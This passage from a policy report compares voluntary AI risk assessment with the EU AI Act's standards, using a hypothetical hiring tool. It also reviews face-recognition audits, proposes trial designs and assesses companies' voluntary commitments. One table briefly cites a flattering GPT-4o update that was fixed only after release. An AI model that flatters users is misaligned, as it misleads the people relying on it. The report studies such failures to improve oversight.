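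ISO 31000 also lets an organisation deal with a risk by sharing it, for example through insurance. Suppose the vendor expects discrimination claims to cost €40,000 a year and buys a policy that pays 90% of every claim. Its expected loss from claims falls to €4,000, but the tool disadvantages as many women as before.

ISO 31000 would cover fairness to applicants if a vendor made it an objective. But the vendor would be free to choose a different objective, or to trade some fairness for revenue.

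By contrast, prEN 18228 covers only harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can affect these. If someone stole a server with applications on it, the draft would cover the exposure of applicants' health details but not the price of a new server. The insurance policy would be irrelevant because it doesn't make harm to any applicant less likely or less severe.

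To set the objective criteria that the draft requires, the provider needs a policy on acceptable risk, a process for deciding which individual risks are acceptable, and another for judging all the remaining risks together. One annex covers the evidence behind the criteria. The provider must also consider the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competing tools kept the shortlisting gap below one percentage point, the vendor would probably struggle to defend a limit of two points, even if it had written the limit down before the trial.

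However, the draft does not set an acceptable level of risk. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can't set one for every sector, and propose adding sector-specific standards with their own thresholds. None of the ten areas in the Commission's request is specific to recruitment, so the vendor will have to choose and justify its own risk limit even if every requested standard is finished and cited.

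This fits poorly with the Commission's checklist because "acceptable" leaves providers plenty of room for arbitrary choices. The Commission may still accept it, since the Act also lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity, because the EU hasn't cited that standard under the Act. The Commission considered whether the standard could cover Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. It concluded that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

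*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) explains the second difference. An auditor using 42001 examines whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while an auditor using EN 18286 examines whether the provider's quality system keeps each product in a defined set compliant with the Act throughout its life. Auditors using 42001 may sample only a few of a company's products, but under EN 18286 the company needs evidence for every product its quality system covers.

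Naderi and colleagues compare the two standards and find a high overlap in all six management areas they examine, including planning, documents and the responsibilities of senior managers. They list nine things that EN 18286 adds, such as a strategy for complying with the Act, checks on each system's design, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The comparison is useful, but they work for BSI, which sells certification, training and testing, so they have an interest in companies wanting both standards. Their slides also state that every high-risk system needs a third-party assessment, which is wrong for the ranking tool and most other systems on the Annex III list.

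The two standards also treat data differently. 42001 lets a company leave out controls on data if it gives a justification, but Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have procedures for managing data.

EN 18286 is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product's conformity, so a vendor could follow it and still set a poor limit on the shortlisting gap. Because the vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself, it doesn't need a certificate for EN 18286.

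Providers of products that aren't high-risk could use EN 18286 voluntarily. By Naderi and colleagues' count, about 47% of its clauses would apply to these products as written, 37% would need reinterpreting, and 16% are tied so closely to the high-risk rules that little of them would apply. The maker of the shopping chatbot could use the clauses on design checks and skip those on dealing with regulators.

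### What the vendor can reuse

Suppose the vendor has completed a thorough assessment using the NIST framework, including the trials, the user study and the release record. The table compares the vendor's files with the Act's requirements and shows the relevant European standard ("prEN" means a draft).

| EU requirement | Standard | What the vendor has | Result | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
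| Article 9: intended purpose and misuse | prEN 18228 | A description of the tool and a list of foreseeable misuse | Reusable | Check that the sales pages match |
| Article 9: risks and limits | prEN 18228 | Rated risks and a stated risk tolerance | Reusable with changes | Separate out risks to the company; set limits on harm to applicants |
| Article 10: data | prEN 18284 | Comparisons of how the tool ranks men and women | Reusable with changes | Document where the training data came from and whom they represent |
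| Article 11: technical documentation | EN 18286, in part | Test results and the release record | Reusable with changes | Add the design, the data sources and a history of versions |
| Article 12: logs | prEN 18229-1 | Saved test outputs only | Missing | Build automatic logging into the tool |
| Article 13: instructions | prEN 18229-1 | Internal notes on the tool's limits | Reusable with changes | Rewrite them for employers |
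| Article 14: human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | A study of how many errors recruiters catch | Reusable with changes | Let recruiters override and stop the tool |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and security | prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18282 | Error counts and red-team results for the current version | Reusable | Declare the accuracy in the instructions |
| Article 17: quality management | EN 18286 | A release procedure and a named approver | Reusable with changes | Add a compliance strategy and a procedure for dealing with authorities |
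| Article 72: monitoring after sale | EN 18286 | A quarterly check of the shortlisting gap | Reusable with changes | Turn it into a written plan for the whole tool |
| Article 73: serious incidents | EN 18286 | Nothing | Missing | Decide who reports incidents, and how |
| Declaration, CE marking and registration | None | Nothing | Missing | Complete these once the assessment is finished |

Two of the twelve rows can be reused more or less as they are, seven need changes and three are missing. These counts are a poor guide to the work involved, because the declaration is a short document but finding out where the training data came from could take weeks, especially if the engineer who collected them has left.

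Risk tolerance needs the most careful rewriting. Under the NIST framework, the vendor might have recorded that it will tolerate two discrimination complaints a year. That figure is usable for planning a legal budget, but it would be a bad limit on harm because applicants who don't know how the tool ranked them won't complain. The vendor needs a measure closer to its two-point limit on the shortlisting gap, and a reason for choosing two points.

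The risk list is easier to convert. For example, the vendor may have rated the impact of claims over biased rankings as high, then reduced it to low because its customer contracts cap its liability. The cap does nothing for applicants, so the vendor has to remove it from the entry and rate the risk again. The rating may return to high, which would show that the vendor had no safeguard for applicants.

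Even good tests can use data that doesn't represent applicants in the EU. If the vendor ran its trials mostly with employers in Britain, it should check whether the results hold in Ireland, the only EU country in the tool's intended market. Irish applicants have different school qualifications, which a scoring model trained on British CVs might undervalue.

The vendor can reuse test results only if they apply to the version on sale. The results for version 1 explain why the vendor retrained the tool, but they don't show that version 2 complies. Someone else should also be able to repeat the tests. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so Bisconti and Galisai argue that a repeated test should produce similar measurements but needn't produce identical text. If the vendor summarised the same 300 applications three times and found two, five and three invented qualifications,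 it should report all three counts, with the model version and settings.

### Good preparation or false confidence

The reasons to do voluntary work early are mostly practical. Bisconti and Galisai point out that existing management standards and risk frameworks already contain many of the processes that the Act's standards will require. A vendor that starts now can also spread out the slow work. If it waits until November 2027 to arrange a trial with 10,000 applications, it won't have time to retrain the tool if the trial goes badly. If an early assessment shows that the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, the vendor can fix this well before the law requires it to check for bias.

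The opposite worry is that a company will assume its existing process is enough. Naderi and colleagues find a high overlap in management areas such as policies, reviews and assigned responsibilities, which are what managers see most. The gaps are mainly in the controls on each product. A director who reads that the company's existing system overlaps heavily with EN 18286 could easily conclude that little remains to be done, even though nobody has checked how the tool treats dyslexic applicants.

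An early assessment can also make a weak limit harder to change. A team that has used a two-point limit for 18 months and told its customers about it will probably find reasons to keep it when stricter limits become common.

The practical case seems stronger for the ranking tool, because the vendor's voluntary work is mostly tests of the tool itself, which it would need anyway. The worry about false confidence applies more to a vendor whose only voluntary work is a 42001 certificate. Nobody can yet compare how the two kinds of vendor fare under the high-risk requirements.

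The vendor can check whether its confidence is justified without much work. It could give its files to the employment lawyer who reviews its releases and ask the lawyer to find one document for each requirement, each about the version on sale. Anything the lawyer can't find in an afternoon should count as missing. The logs are the best place to start, because the vendor can write instructions or a compliance strategy later but can't recreate the record of a ranking it never stored.

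## Evidence that assessments find problems and get them fixed

It is hard to say whether voluntary risk assessment makes AI products safer, because hardly anyone has measured its effect. The best before-and-after evidence comes from face recognition and related software, but it supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw.

### Four claims

Someone who says that an assessment "worked" could mean any of these:

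| Claim | What would support it for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| The vendor completed the assessment | A list of harms, test results and a signed release record |
| The assessment found a real problem | A shortlisting gap that someone else can reproduce |
| The vendor fixed the problem | A retest of the version that employers actually use |
| People suffered less harm | More qualified women with career breaks getting interviews than would have got them without the assessment |

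Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. The vendor might complete every form and find nothing, or find the gap and sell the tool anyway. It might also retrain the tool and pass the retest without helping anyone, because recruiters themselves reject applicants with four years missing from their CVs.

The claim about harm is the hardest to support because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the assessment. If the engineers were already planning to remove employment dates because the software kept misreading them, the women who benefited would have done so anyway.

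### How little anyone has measured

There are hundreds of tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, questionnaires and software that tests for unfairness. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,313 papers and narrowed them to 226 tools with concrete instructions. It then looked for any sign that a tool's creators had checked whether the tool was usable or effective.

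They found such a sign for 82 tools (36%) and none for the other 144. (The paper gives 151 at one point, which doesn't match its percentages.) The standard was low, because a test of the tool's own code counted, as did a hypothetical case study, such as a description of how an invented company would use a checklist. Kim and colleagues, a team with the same two lead researchers, later wrote that about two-thirds of tools lacked even "suggestive" evidence.

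ALTAI, the European questionnaire, is one of the 82 tools, so a tool can pass this check even if no one has shown that it makes products safer. About 78% of the 82 address developers' work, while fewer than 10% address the people an AI system affects, such as job applicants.

The review covers only published work, so it would miss any tests that companies ran privately. Kuehnert and colleagues also note that experts built some of the other 144 tools after wide consultation. Those tools may work well, but a vendor choosing between them can't tell whether they do.

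*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) covers 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools. Most described small studies, often in a lab, of whether the tool was easy to use. Few examined effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as the extent to which using a tool causes its intended outcome.

Showing that Microsoft's template is effective would take evidence that teams who fill it in build fairer products than they otherwise would have. If the vendor watched five product managers fill it in and learned that they find the questions clear, that would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the template makes products fairer.

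Berman and colleagues think AI researchers could learn from education, where people have argued for decades about which new curricula work. The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse, which judges the quality of studies of teaching methods so that schools know which results to trust. Schools differ as much as software companies do, so the variety of AI products is not a good reason to avoid a similar effort for AI.

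In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST promised that evaluations of its framework "will be part of future NIST activities", including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy. Nearly four years later, it does not appear to have published one, and a revision already under way may replace version 1.0 before anyone finds out whether it worked. NIST encourages companies to evaluate how the framework affects them and lists nine benefits they can expect. These include clearer documentation, explicit decisions on whether to go ahead and a better organisational culture, but not a fall in the number of people harmed.

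### Face analysis before and after a public audit

The clearest before-and-after comparison is eight years old and comes from an audit that the companies didn't ask for. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photo whether someone is a man or a woman. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii each sold a version to other developers. For the test, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photos of members of parliament that were more balanced by sex and skin tone than earlier collections. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

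The researchers sent each company the results in December 2017, without naming its rivals, and published them with all the names in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (audited) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
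| Megvii (audited) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM (audited) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos (not audited) | No data | 6.6% | No data | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (not audited) | No data | 8.7% | No data | 31.4 points |

All three audited companies had released new versions within seven months. These versions still worked least well for women with darker skin, but Microsoft and Megvii had nearly closed the gap and IBM had halved it.

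The audit probably caused much of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the timing fits. The error rate for women with darker skin fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, depending on the company, while the rate for men with lighter skin hardly changed. This would be expected if the companies had worked on the fault the audit exposed, but a general improvement would also have shown up mainly among darker-skinned women, because the software already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

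Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a comparison group for improvement, because nobody had run this test on their products in 2017. Amazon's gap might have shrunk to 31 points from, say, 45 without any audit, or it might not have changed. Without the earlier figures, nobody can calculate how much more the audited companies improved. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't draw conclusions about Amazon's and Kairos's rate of progress.

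IBM's figures show why someone other than the vendor should do the retest. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, which left out many of the hard cases.

The improvement may also be narrower than it looks in the table. The researchers had not shared their photos, but their description was detailed enough for a company to build a similar collection and tune its software to it. Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising who they are. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 face recognition algorithms for NIST and found that many still wrongly matched photos of two different people much more often for some ethnic groups than for others.

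Nobody measured whether the new versions reduced harm. IBM may have caused some harm in responding to the audit, because it built a more diverse set of training photos from pictures posted on Flickr without asking the people in them. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or paused sales of face recognition to the police. That may have mattered more to the public than a lower error rate, but the protests were so large that it is hard to say how much the audit contributed.

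The case is good evidence that a public audit can find a real problem and get companies to fix it. It is much weaker evidence that voluntary assessment can do the same, because newspapers published the results for IBM, Microsoft and Megvii next to those of their competitors. The vendor of the ranking tool runs its trials in private, so it faces no such pressure.

### NIST's face recognition tests

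NIST's tests of face recognition are closer to voluntary assessment. Developers choose whether to submit an algorithm, and submission is free. NIST runs each algorithm on a large collection of photos that it never releases, then publishes the results under the developer's name. A developer can submit a new version every four months, according to NIST (2016). By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms for one of the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

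That test covers *verification*, where the software decides whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. Another covers *identification*, where the software searches for a face in a large gallery, such as police mugshots.

Face recognition errors have fallen sharply in both verification and identification. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, repeated a 2013 identification test exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people. The best algorithm of 2013 failed to put the right person among its top 20 candidates in 2.9% of searches, and the best of 2018 failed in 0.15%. Between 2020 and 2025, the best error rates fell by another factor of three for verification and five for identification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).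 The gains seem to be continuing. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced in August that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 version when searching visa and border photos.

Grother and colleagues attribute the twentyfold improvement between 2013 and 2018 to developers' switch to deep neural networks, a much better way of learning from images. NIST was also testing algorithms between 2010 and 2013, when the leading developer cut its misses by about 30% and the other active ones by around 10%. Since NIST tested in both periods, testing alone can't explain why algorithms improved so much more in the second.

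The figures also exaggerate the trend a little, because they describe the best algorithm each year. The best of 350 entries will usually beat the best of 50 even if no developer has learned anything from the tests. Developers with poor products can stay away, and in 2018 a number of companies that claimed to offer face recognition did not take part.

### Did testing close the gaps between groups?

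Differences in accuracy between demographic groups are a better test of whether measuring a problem leads developers to fix it. They are a specific fault, NIST has published figures on them since 2019, and a developer could improve its overall accuracy without addressing them.

The most serious differences are in *false positives*, where the software wrongly matches photos of two different people. These errors can get an innocent person arrested. They happen even with excellent photos, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists training the algorithm on too few faces from some groups as one possible cause.

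The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software and had at least one algorithm among the 20 most accurate. For each company, it tracked how many times more often the software wrongly matched West Africans than Eastern Europeans, women than men, and people over 65 than younger adults. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced all three ratios over time. The ratios grew at SenseTime, and the other four companies had mixed results.

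All eight companies could read NIST's figures, so measuring a fault evidently doesn't guarantee that a company fixes it, though it does seem to help companies that want to. According to the report, Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading face recognition company, said NIST's results had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups. Klare was describing his own company's conduct, and with as few as four versions per company, some of the trends could be chance. Still, this is about as close as the evidence comes to following individual products through repeated voluntary tests.

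The ratio can rise without anyone being worse off. Suppose one version wrongly matches 10 in 100,000 pairs of men and 30 in 100,000 pairs of women, and the next version wrongly matches 1 and 5. The ratio rises from 3 to 5, but women face a sixth as many errors as before. People can quote the absolute numbers to show progress or the ratio to show neglect, so an assessor should report both.

Large differences between demographic groups remain. Among the ten best algorithms in March 2025, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for people from West Africa as for people from Eastern Europe. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June, Grother (2026) describes "broad durable gains" in accuracy but also reports that one algorithm wrongly matched young men from Eastern Europe about once in 24,000 comparisons and young men from West Africa about once in 1,550. Klare estimates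 the difference between racial groups in practice at a factor of only about 1.5. The photos from different countries may differ in lighting or cameras, and mislabelled photos could account for some of the false matches.

A NIST draft in 2022 found that the differences between groups had shrunk as developers worked on them, though it was hard to say by how much, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST also tests software that estimates people's ages. The newest algorithms for this have lower errors and smaller differences between groups, as Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026.

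### From better software to less harm

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit. US police had run a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a man in a hood, and the software returned Gatlin as a possible match. They then steered the victim towards identifying him, which they later admitted was improper. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests of this kind had been documented in the US, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

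NIST's tests could not have prevented what the police did next. NIST has also tested algorithms on frames from surveillance videos, but the low error rates above come from much clearer photos. Errors become much more common even when the task is only moderately harder. The best algorithm for matching police photos missed about one match in 500, but it missed about one in 30 when matching a kiosk photo to a gallery of visa photos.

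Better software can also lead to more mistakes in total, because people use it more. If the error rate fell to a fifth of its earlier level and police ran ten times as many searches, the number of wrong matches would double. The nine documented arrests don't show whether harm is rising or falling, because nobody knows how many wrongful arrests went unnoticed or how many more there would have been with 2013 software.

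The ranking tool has the same weakness. The vendor can narrow the shortlisting gap in a trial, but applicants benefit only if recruiters use the new version roughly as they did in the trial.

### Sorting the evidence

The table sorts the evidence by the four claims and includes cases from earlier stages of the assessment. It leaves out the two reviews of responsible-AI tools, which don't follow any product.

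| Evidence | Completed? | Found a real problem? | Fixed it? | Less harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk sections in Hugging Face model cards | In 14% of cards, mostly with no real content | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft's nearly 2,500 product reviews | Yes | In the published cases | In the published cases | Unknown |
| OpenAI's review of the flattering GPT-4o update | Yes | No, apart from some testers' unease | Only after release | No |
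| Kim and colleagues' two trials | In part | Yes | No repairs reported | Unknown |
| Government tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the companies' account | Unknown |
| Raji and Buolamwini's repeat audit | Yes | Yes | Largely, on the same test | Unknown |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Yes | Yes | At some companies | Unknown |

There is fairly good evidence that assessments can find real problems. There is less evidence on repairs, and much of it comes from the companies that made them. The last column is nearly empty because, as of 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that follows ordinary AI products after a voluntary assessment and compares the harm they cause with that of similar products that did not have one. The closest work from the past two years is probably the follow-up survey on surprising stories about harm, which relied on practitioners'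 own accounts.

### Why cause is hard to show

Comparing companies that assess their products with companies that don't could fill the last column, but it is likely to mislead, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer. Suppose there are 100 careful companies, of which 10% have a serious incident each year, and 100 careless ones, of which 30% do. Suppose also that assessment has no effect, but 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones choose it.

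| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Companies with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 80 | 20 | 8 + 6 = 14 out of 100 |
| Not assessed | 20 | 80 | 2 + 24 = 26 out of 100 |

Assessment can appear to cut incidents by almost half even when it has no effect. Within a single company, the bias can instead make assessment look less effective than it is. Microsoft sends its most sensitive products for extra review, so those products might well cause more incidents than the rest even if the review helps a lot.

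Following one company over time can also mislead, because companies often start to take assessment seriously after something has gone wrong. If the vendor commissions a review after a quarter with 12 complaints, when it normally gets about five, the next quarter will probably have fewer complaints whatever the reviewer does.

Assessors also tend to report on their own work, and they have little reason to publish failures, such as a company's review that missed a fault or an assessment firm's trial in which its method made no difference. Readers therefore see the successes, along with a few failures that became public anyway.

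Prevented harms are even harder to count. A woman who gets an interview because the vendor retrained the tool doesn't know that an earlier version would have ranked her 150th. A company that assesses its products also usually watches them more closely and notices more of what goes wrong. Suppose serious incidents occur in 30 of 100 unassessed products and 15 of 100 assessed ones. If companies notice only half of the incidents in the unassessed products but all of those in the assessed ones, they will report 15 for each group.

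Individual disasters don't resolve the matter either, because they don't show how often precautions work. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched one of them, an 11-year-old girl. US regulators found that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before or after installing it. A competent assessment would very likely have caught this. But New York's police had a detailed protocol that treated a match as only a lead, and they still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man the victim had first described.

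### A fair trial

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. Researchers could recruit companies that are willing to have their products assessed and randomly choose half to start now. The others would carry on as usual for a year and then get the same assessment, so no company would have to give it up by joining. Both groups would then have roughly the same mix of careful and careless companies. Kim and colleagues left this kind of trial for later.

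The researchers should define a serious incident before the trial starts. For hiring tools, it might be a shortlisting gap above a set limit, or a false summary that keeps a qualified person from getting an interview. Outside testers should check every product for these incidents in the same way, using records of real use and without knowing which trial group the product belongs to. The researchers shouldn't rely on companies to report the incidents.

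The number of products needed depends on how common incidents are and how much the assessment reduces them. If *p*₁ is the share of products with an incident in the comparison group and *p*₂ the share in the assessed group, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

products. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If assessment cut serious incidents from 30% of products to 15%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0225, or about 120 products in each group.

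| Products with a serious incident | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Falls from 30% to 15% | About 120 |
| Falls from 30% to 25% | About 1,250 |
| Falls from 3% to 1.5% | About 1,500 |

A trial with 240 products would be large but not unreasonable, given that Microsoft alone reviews ten times as many in a year. Small trials would be close to useless. If Singapore's programme had split its 30 applications into two groups of 15, it would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting even the fall from 30% to 15%. No realistic trial would be big enough to detect a change in rare disasters, such as a product causing someone's death, so researchers would have to measure more common events that tend to precede such disasters.

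The figure of 120 also assumes that the products are independent of each other, which they won't be if several come from the same company. A team in the comparison group could pick up ideas from an assessed team at the same company, so it would be better to assign whole companies to the groups at random. But products from one company tend to share strengths and faults, so each additional one adds less information. With four products per company and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3, to about 156 products from 39 companies.

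The researchers would also have to decide what the comparison group does. If it carries on as usual, the study would show whether assessment is worth doing at all. But an assessment might take a team 200 hours, and 200 hours of ordinary bug-fixing would probably prevent some incidents too. If the comparison group spends the same number of hours on ordinary testing, the study would show whether the lists of harms, the criteria fixed in advance and the sign-offs add anything. A vendor with 15 employees would probably learn more from this second comparison, because it would have to take the hours from other work.

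In the EU, researchers have little time left to run the simplest study of hiring tools, which would compare companies that assess their tools with companies that don't. Conformity assessments become compulsory in December 2027, and after that companies can't legally launch a new hiring tool without one. Researchers could still compare companies that do the legal minimum with companies that also bring in an outside tester.

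## Whether companies do what they volunteered to do

The vendor of the ranking tool could promise employers a yearly assessment and stop after the first. Unless a contract required yearly assessments, the vendor would probably face no penalty, and its customers might never notice. The largest AI companies have made similar promises to governments, and researchers have looked for evidence that the companies kept them.

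### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, report publicly on what the models can do, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The commitments carried no penalties, and no official had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

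Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and awarded a point only if they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

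On average, the companies earned a little over half of the 30 possible points. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, some of the high scores reflect work the companies would have done anyway.

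The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, including some that mostly don't develop models. The companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report faults, for example by paying rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps market them. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but companies that made no image or audio models got those points automatically.

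A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, so a company might guard its model weights well but not say so, partly because the details could help a thief. A point can be weak evidence that a company kept its commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta's permissive chatbot rules on children became public the following August.

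The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment and what they changed.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, launched in February 2025, comes closer to this recommendation. Participating companies answer 39 questions about how they find and reduce AI risks, who is responsible, and what they disclose. The OECD publishes the answers.

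By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports under the HAIP framework (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). Nine were Japanese and seven were American. Three of the 24 had fewer than ten employees. But fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped develop the framework submitted a report.

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies often failed to separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and they described red teaming and safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. The reports are hard to compare because they ran from 9 to 60 pages and most either described a whole company's approach or mixed it with details of particular models.

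Some answers give little detail, partly because many of the questions only ask whether a company does something. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains the company's red teaming at length, but answers only "yes" to the question of whether Microsoft uses incident reports to help identify risks. A reader can't tell which incidents Microsoft looked at or whether any of them led to a change in a product.

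Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can still help a company notice gaps and settle who is responsible for what. An employer choosing a ranking tool would get much less from the report, since a report on a company's general approach needn't mention the tool.

### When a company rewrites its own rules

A company can also stay within its own rules by changing them. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer contains that promise in its original form. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and some of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic also added public safety goals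 and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders will review.

Anthropic said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It also said that some of the security it had planned would be very hard for one company to achieve alone, and that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

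Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a draft and told Time he was worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment causing alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Other companies' promises now look less reliable, since they face the same pressure. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change and gave its reasons, so outsiders could compare the two versions and object. The ranking tool's vendor should do the same if it loosens its two-point limit on the shortlisting gap. Otherwise, an employer who sees only a new limit of five points would not know that the tool had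 failed the old one.

### A test from the chemical industry

The chemical industry provides better evidence on voluntary commitments, because economists and management researchers have studied a similar programme there. The US chemical manufacturers' association launched Responsible Care a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. In its early years, the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

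*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other US chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used the emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. After accounting for plant size and type, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

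The companies chose whether to join, so the programme may not have slowed their improvement. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat membership as evidence of improvement. The same caution applies to a voluntary AI code on a vendor's website.

Responsible Care seems to have worked better for accidents than for emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that members' plants had fewer accidents than similar plants owned by other companies. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its staff, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. The ranking tool's vendor similarly has a stronger incentive to prevent bad summaries than unfair rankings, because its customers notice bad summaries more readily.

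The law required chemical companies to report their emissions in the same units every year. AI companies have no equivalent requirement to report wrongly rejected applicants or invented qualifications, so researchers couldn't yet repeat this study for AI. AI products also change much faster than chemical plants, so a code of practice goes out of date sooner. But the central problem is the same, because companies that ignore an AI commitment can also share the credit for signing it.

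### New York's compulsory audits

Making risk assessments mandatory doesn't guarantee better results. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports in total by early November 2024.

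The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. The law covers a tool only if it replaces a human decision or substantially assists one, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test, so one that uses the ranking tool could publish nothing on the grounds that its recruiters make the decisions. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that has no tool or one that ignores the law.

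The city did little to find out which it was. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller cited poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks. The city had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The city had received two complaints in two years.

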